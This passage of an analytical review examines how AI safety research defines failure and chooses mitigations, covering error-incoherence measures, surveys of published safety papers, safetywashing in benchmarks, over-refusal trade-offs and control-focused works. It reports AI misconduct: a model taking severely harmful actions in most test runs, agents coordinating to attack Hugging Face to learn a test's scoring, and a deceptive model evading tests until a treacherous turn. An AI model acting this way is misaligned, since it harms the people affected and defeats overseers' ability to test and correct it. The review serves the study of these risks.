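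The paper recommends more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, which belong to the bias term. It divides bias into the model's failure to pursue its training objective and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. It predicts that greater capability will shrink the variance and the first kind of bias but not the second, so a very capable model would pursue a badly chosen objective very well.

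Hägele and colleagues' argument is reasonable, but it depends more on a prediction about capability than on their measurements. They believe that none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified objective, so their experiments provide almost no evidence about how often that problem occurs. Their definition led them to ask which errors will remain, and they based their answer on their prediction about capability.

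### What the measure leaves out

"Incoherent" ordinarily describes someone who contradicts themselves or cannot stick to a plan, but the error-incoherence score does not match that meaning. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero, while one that fails once in a million attempts at a single test scores 0.999999, whether that failure was a typing error or a disaster. Critics objected to this soon after publication. The researchers accepted part of the objection and revised the blog post to make clear that they were measuring the make-up of the errors, separately from how many there are.

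Other explanations could also fit the experiments' results. For example, a question might have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

A wrong answer in a science exam is also weak evidence about goals. A model that consistently picks the wrong chemical may simply not know the chemistry, but the formula counts this as bias, just as it would deliberate deception. The researchers reply that a consistently deceptive AI would show up as bias, and that trends measured across models are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The point about deception holds only if the tests include a situation in which the AI would act on its real aims, because an AI waiting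 for a treacherous turn would pass every other test.

Scattered errors can have different causes too. If an agent reads a safety warning early in a long task and loses track of it before it matters, repeating the warning just before the decision could fix the problem. If the agent never looks for the warning, training it to check before acting could fix that. If it weighs the warning against its instructions and chooses badly, it needs better training in what to value. Researchers could distinguish these causes by repeating the warning, or by giving the agent a chance to ask, and seeing which failures disappear.

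Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the finding about scatter but rejects its use as a guide for regulators. Kinne worries about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent and keep passing the usual checks while gradually ceasing to match reality. The formula would count this as bias if the correct answers were up to date. It would miss drift wherever the test questions did not cover what had changed, which is likely in a hospital or a bank. Kinne also founded VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting epistemic drift. The warning may still be right, but Kinne's definition of failure clearly matches the mitigation Kinne offers.

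The break-ins of 2026 give a rough check on the prediction. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. If each run is scored as pass or fail, the error-incoherence is only 0.2, so the failure in that situation was mostly systematic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, which is better evidence for the advice to study reward hacking than for the idea that models fail by getting distracted. But both cases are known because something went badly wrong, and scattered failures may seldom be reported.

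### What gets published

If how companies define failure determined what they research, those that warn of uncontrollable AI would mostly study how to control it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
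| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, or deliberately built examples of misalignment | 7 |
| Safe-by-design systems, or making models forget dangerous skills | 4 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developers | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: reputation, regulation, and making products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers, which probably helps explain why it has the most papers. The commercial explanation fits the 19 papers on models' internal workings less well, because studying those workings is also one of the main hopes for catching a deceptive AI.

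The absence of papers on interactions between AI systems looks worse in hindsight, since OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face two years later. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that this topic would progress slowly without outside funding. They did not count unpublished work, and they deliberately excluded research on correcting systems after release, so their count cannot show how much companies neglected recovery.

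*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, including work on systems already in use. The companies' safety research focused increasingly on training and testing before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, and four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering.

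Strauss and colleagues offer both of the explanations considered here, blaming commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Both explanations predict research on models before release, so the count cannot distinguish between them. The universities have no AI product to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the high-risk areas. One likely reason is that companies hold the records of how people use their systems, so outsiders cannot see the failures they would need to study.

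A wider review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), also found that most work addressed failures that are easy to test. It covered 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call undesirable behaviour, which includes resistance to correction and existential risk. The most common kind of work was a new algorithm with an experiment to test it.

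Part of this pattern comes from how the review searched for papers. The search required words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it would miss a paper on resilience or recovery that used none of them. It also left out the online forums that host much of the argument about existential risk. The review is therefore better evidence of what journals publish than of what safety researchers worry about. An older count, *AI safety* (2020), had the same limitation. It found that reward hacking and interruptibility, the study of agents that people can safely stop, got less attention than other technical topics, and suggested that some organisations might be choosing not to publish such work.

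### Safety scores and ability

A benchmark turns a definition of failure into a score that researchers can compete to improve. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether better safety scores simply reflect more capable models. The researchers combined each model's results on a dozen ability tests into one capability score, then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

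| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

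For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 68%. A company could therefore raise its ETHICS score by training a bigger model and call the result safety progress, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by safetywashing. The correlation can depend as much on the formula used as on the subject being measured. For calibration, or whether a model is as confident as it should be, one standard measure had a 96% correlation with accuracy and another only 20%.

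These results are from 2024, and later work complicates them. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was largely unrelated to how readily models misused dangerous tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether results on a safety test correlate with capability can depend on how the test is scored. In one such test, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The headline score correlated strongly with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless had almost no correlation with it.

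The headline score, F1, can also reward a model for labeling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

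In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B scored best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, so the benchmark determined whether it looked like the safest model or one of the worst. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar conflict among 134 models. Those that did best on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worst on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether models refuse too much.

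Researchers often choose test material because it is easy to get. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends mapping what researchers can and cannot measure, so that they don't mistake an easily measured risk for the whole problem.

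It is less clear that benchmarks determine what companies do. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One thought companies often publish benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Those working in industry said they based real decisions on deliberate attacks, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. With only five interviewees, recruited largely through the interviewers' own contacts, the study cannot represent the industry. If these five are typical, though, benchmarks influence academic papers more than they influence the safeguards in products.

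### What counts as AI safety

Ren and colleagues respond to the problem by proposing to define AI safety as research goals that experiments can separate from general improvements in capability. In this case, the definition follows from the measurement. This definition would discourage safetywashing, but it would also exclude some work that prevents harm. For example, better recognition of pedestrians might have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe, but it is an ordinary gain in accuracy.

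Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broader field. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who work on other dangers, and may lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They would treat AI safety as a branch of technological safety, alongside safety in aviation and medicine, while keeping existential risk as one of its subjects.

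In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a standard engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They describe how AI researchers have extended it outwards, to social injustice and human extinction, and downwards, to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. Psychologists have observed the same process with words such as "bullying", which once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child and now covers shunning a colleague.

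Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, because a chatbot that talks to millions of people can cause kinds of harm that a pressure valve cannot. On this account, new products can change the definition and the mitigation together. They take no position on whether the broader meaning is better overall. One practical drawback is that two organisations can both promise "safe AI" but mean that they will prevent entirely different things.

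### When the definition changes

A more direct test is whether the mitigation changes when the definition does. When Christiano's definition changed, his mitigation went from searching for catastrophes before release to retraining afterwards. OpenAI's mitigation barely changed when the company adopted California's much lower harm threshold.

The ten works below, all described earlier, illustrate the four types of definition but are not a representative sample of the field.

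| Work | What counts as failure | Type | Main mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002) | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Unrecoverable state | Prevention: research and control of dangerous technologies |
| Soares and colleagues (2015) | An AI that resists correction | Loss of control | Prevention: agents designed to accept shutdown |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | Wrong answers after small changes to a picture | Failure rate | Prevention: adversarial training |
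| Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) | A state the robot cannot leave by itself | Unrecoverable state | Detection and prevention: block actions it could not undo |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2022) | An injury that gets past a filter | Failure rate, standing in for a catastrophe | Prevention: adversarial training |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions in damage | Catastrophic event | Prevention: safeguards before release |
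| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | People losing influence over society | Loss of control | Prevention, with some detection: limit AI's influence and measure people's |
| Stix and colleagues (2025) | Three degrees of lost control | Loss of control | Prevention: fewer tools and permissions |
| Hägele and colleagues (2026) | Errors, split into consistent and scattered | Failure rate | Prevention: research on reward hacking |
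| NIST, NSA and CISA (2026) | Agents crossing limits without instructions | Loss of control | Detection and recovery: monitor, shut down, strengthen containment |

Works that define failure as a catastrophe or an unrecoverable state recommend prevention, as one would expect. All three works that measure failure rates also recommend prevention, although one would expect more detection and repair from them, since people can usually correct a single error. Mądry and colleagues most likely did so because they were studying how to train classifiers, and their definition didn't describe what happens after a wrong answer. Ziegler and colleagues had a better reason, since they were using harmless fiction to practise for failures that must not happen even once.

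The four works on loss of control differ most in how early they place failure. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that people could hardly reverse, whereas the US agencies place failure early enough for a shutdown to help. Stix and colleagues are an exception to the link between definition and mitigation, because they distinguish degrees of failure but recommend the same restrictions for the two worst.
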